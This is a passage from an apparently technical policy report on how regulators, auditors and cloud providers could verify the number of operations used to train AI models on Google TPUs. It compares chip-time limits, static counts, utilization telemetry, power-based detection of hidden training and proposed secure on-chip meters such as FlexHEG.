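| 2.6 × 10^24 | 36% | Ordinary for a large training run |
| 4 × 10^23 | 5% | Possible, but low enough to need an explanation |

The limit can expose a claim that is too high, but a developer close to a legal threshold is more likely to want to make one that is too low. Chip time is weak evidence against a low claim because the utilization of AI chips ranges from below 1% to around 90%, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The same 45 days could therefore represent 6.6 × 10^24 FLOPs or less than a ninetieth of that.

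For this reason, the limit is most useful for ruling customers out. A regulator who rules a customer out must use the fastest number format that counts under the law. The developer's bfloat16 limit is below 10^25, but at the v6e's 8-bit rate its chips could have performed up to 1.46 × 10^25 integer operations.

At the 8-bit rate, 10^25 operations take at least 1.5 million chip-hours on a v6e, or about 600,000 on Ironwood at the rate Google advertises. A customer with fewer chip-hours can't have run that many operations on those chips, and establishing this doesn't require inspecting its programs.

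The argument works only if the list of chips is complete, including chips from other providers and any that generated synthetic training data. The peak rate also has to include the vector unit, which could raise the limit by one or two percent.

### What agreement between sources adds

An auditor can narrow the range below this limit by comparing a static count with a measurement. In the example, suppose the average TensorCore utilization over the 45 days was 37%, and that this really is a share of the peak bfloat16 rate:

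| Source | Calculation | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time | Limit at the peak rate | At most 7.3 × 10^24 |
| Static count and reported steps | 3 × 10^15 × 2,048 × 420,000 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| TensorCore utilization | 37% of the limit | 2.7 × 10^24 |

The last two totals differ by about 5%, which padding could easily explain. If utilization had been 70%, the measured total would be 5.1 × 10^24, and the declared program would account for only half of it. The auditor would then know that something was missing, though the cause could be harmless, such as custom kernels that the static count left out.

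Agreement like this is realistic for long runs. Pedersen and colleagues tracked a training run on 6,144 GPUs for 711 hours and found that the utilization figures from the counters and the training software agreed to within one percentage point on average.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) recommends using several independent data sources, because a false report would then have to be consistent with all of them. It also suggests power measurements as a check on other metrics.

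The sources have to be actually independent. XProf's FLOP rate can't confirm the compiler's count, because OpenXLA calculates the rate from that count. A static count and a hardware counter total have much less in common, since one comes from the program's graph and the other from the chip, but both pass through software that Google writes. This minor concern becomes serious when Google has a stake in the result, as it does in a report about its own models.

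### When a customer reports to Google

A law or a contract might require a cloud customer to tell Google how many operations it used. Google can calculate an upper limit itself because it allocated the chips and billed the customer for them. Google needs the customer's cooperation to get a more precise total, because the program and the telemetry collector are on machines the customer controls.

Google could ask customers for the program and repeat the static count. Customers may well refuse, since some are frontier labs whose AI models compete with Google's. An outside auditor with a duty of confidentiality could do the count instead and give Google only the total.

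### When Google reports on a customer

A provider could also report its customers' computing to a government. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how this could work for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. Twice a year, providers would report the operations used by each customer, calculated as

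FLOPs = peak FLOP/s × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators.

The provider would add up the customer's jobs and compare the total with the accelerator-hours it had billed. If the provider couldn't measure utilization, it could assume a default value or estimate the operations from power use. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as medium and consider it feasible within about a year. The method would support rules that don't exist yet, since US export regulations didn't directly cover cloud access to chips as of July 2026.

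The formula would work for TPUs, but it is easy to subtract idle time twice. Suppose a chip runs a program for 12 hours a day at 40% utilization and is idle for the other 12. Google's TensorCore metric should have readings for all 24 hours, so its daily average would be 20%. Multiplying 20% by the 12 active hours would give half the correct total. Google would have to multiply either 40% by the 12 active hours or 20% by all 24.

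Billed chip-hours are strong evidence in this relationship, but they cover only chips that Google rents out, not TPUs in a customer's own data center. A customer can also use other providers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest a platform where providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

### When Google reports on itself

Google trains its own models on its own TPUs, so there is no bill for another party to check. It also designs the chip, writes the compiler and the profiler, and keeps the allocation records. It could probably produce a good total of operations, because its ML Productivity Goodput metric already combines operation counts with chip time. Outsiders could repeat the static count if Google gave them the programs, but they would have to trust Google about how many times each program ran and what else ran.

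The same problem arises with any developer that owns its data center. Petrie and Aarne warn that ordinary accounting might not detect a false statement about how much of the computing went to training. They think cloud providers could act as trusted intermediaries for domestic regulation, but that the parties to an international agreement may not all trust anyone with such detailed access.

Evidence from outside the company's software would have to come from records of how many chips it has, inspections or physical measurements. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that data centers already meter their electricity, but considers this only a rough indication of how much computing they do. According to Ansari, the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report and have no independent technical way to check them.

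### Proposals that use existing records and sensors

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware by how close they are to practical use. Billing records and other data that cloud providers already collect are rated "currently deployable". Counting operations on the chip is rated "requires R&D", meaning the idea is plausible but has no working prototype.

Several proposals therefore begin with chip time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an accounting method for data centers in which the operator declares what its chips did, inspectors verify the declarations, and everyone compares the sum with the chips' total capacity. If too little capacity is left over for a large training run, the operator can't have carried out a secret one. Recomputation complicates the sum, because a developer might declare a run of 10^25 FLOPs when its chips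 executed 1.5 × 10^25.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* offers two ways to deal with this. Inspectors could estimate the executed operations from physical sensors and limit how many a developer may execute for each operation the model requires. Or they could count active chip-hours instead of operations. The paper explicitly includes TPU-hours in this option.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also tests a way to check what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson attached a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and trained a program to recognize the current when the chip is idle or running a finished model, and to flag everything else. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that the operator had tried to disguise. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes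 of hidden training, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

These results are impressive, but the test used a single chip and a small model of 168 million parameters. If every chip had the same false alarm rate, a pod of 9,216 chips would produce about 1,000 false alarms an hour. The method also depends on a reliable recording of the permitted work. It identifies training without counting operations, so it could supplement a meter but not replace one. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power measurements alone only weakly constrain the quantity of computing.

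Reading performance counters with the wrong tool can greatly slow a program. sept-usc's *Wave* is prototype code that uses counters to oversee AI models without access to their private details. It was tested on three Nvidia GPUs, the 4090, 5080 and H100, using Nsight Compute, Nvidia's tool for analysing kernels. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reports that Nsight Compute adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. The paper instead uses nine readings, including power, temperature and memory use, that Nvidia's chips provide once a second without slowing the program.

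The debugging tool causes the slowdown, not the counters themselves. Pedersen and colleagues also used counters but read them through Nvidia's fleet-monitoring software, which adds no measurable running time.

### Proposals for new hardware

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) lists secure meters among the components that future AI chips might need, along with monotonic counters, which can only go up, and protection against physical tampering.

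Ansari compares three designs for counting operations on the chip. The first spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 0.5% of the transistors on an Nvidia H100. The second puts the AI chip in a protected enclosure with a separate processor that monitors the chip's instructions and data. The third, which is the cheapest, adapts existing performance counters. Ansari considers it the weakest against a hostile operator, because chip makers designed those counters for debugging, but suggests it for domestic rules where providers cooperate.

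The design with a separate processor is called FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Unlike a total for each chip, it would show which operations went into a particular model. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), every intermediate result would carry a "receipt" with the number of operations used to produce it. Tracing the receipts back to the start of training would give the total for the finished model.

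The main difficulty is double counting. Petrie and Aarne give an example in which one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept a single tally, the first would add the 3,000 operations it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. They solve this by keeping a separate entry for each chip and updating it only when a higher number arrives. A log covering a million chips would be about 30 MB.

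FlexHEG still needs a way to count each chip's operations. Petrie and Aarne suggest performance counters, an analysis of the code that runs, or an estimate from power use. All three have the same weaknesses as the TPU numbers. A secure processor can protect a count from later changes, but it can't fix a count that left out a kernel's operations.

Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widely used. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in FlexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier AI development.

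### Applying these ideas to TPUs

The experiments described here all used Nvidia chips, so their error rates don't carry over to TPUs. Petrie and Aarne want FlexHEG to work with different kinds of AI chips. For outside developers, they favour building it into the network card, which connects a machine to the rest of the data center. A meter there would probably record less on TPUs, because the chips in a slice exchange data over their own links and only traffic leaving the slice would pass through the card.

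Google could provide a useful meter much sooner by documenting what it already has. If it published the formula for TensorCore utilization, outsiders could measure the metric's error for each TPU generation and number format, as Pedersen and colleagues did for Nvidia's counters.

A stronger version would keep running totals of matrix instructions for each number format, and users could not reset them. The chip would sign each reading cryptographically so a recipient could verify which chip it came from and that nobody had changed it. Google could also attach each program's fingerprint and the number of times it ran, so an auditor could compare the static total with the instructions the chip recorded.

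For reports on Google's own models, someone outside the company would also have to examine how the chip produces and signs these readings, because a signature shows where a reading came from but not whether the counter is accurate.
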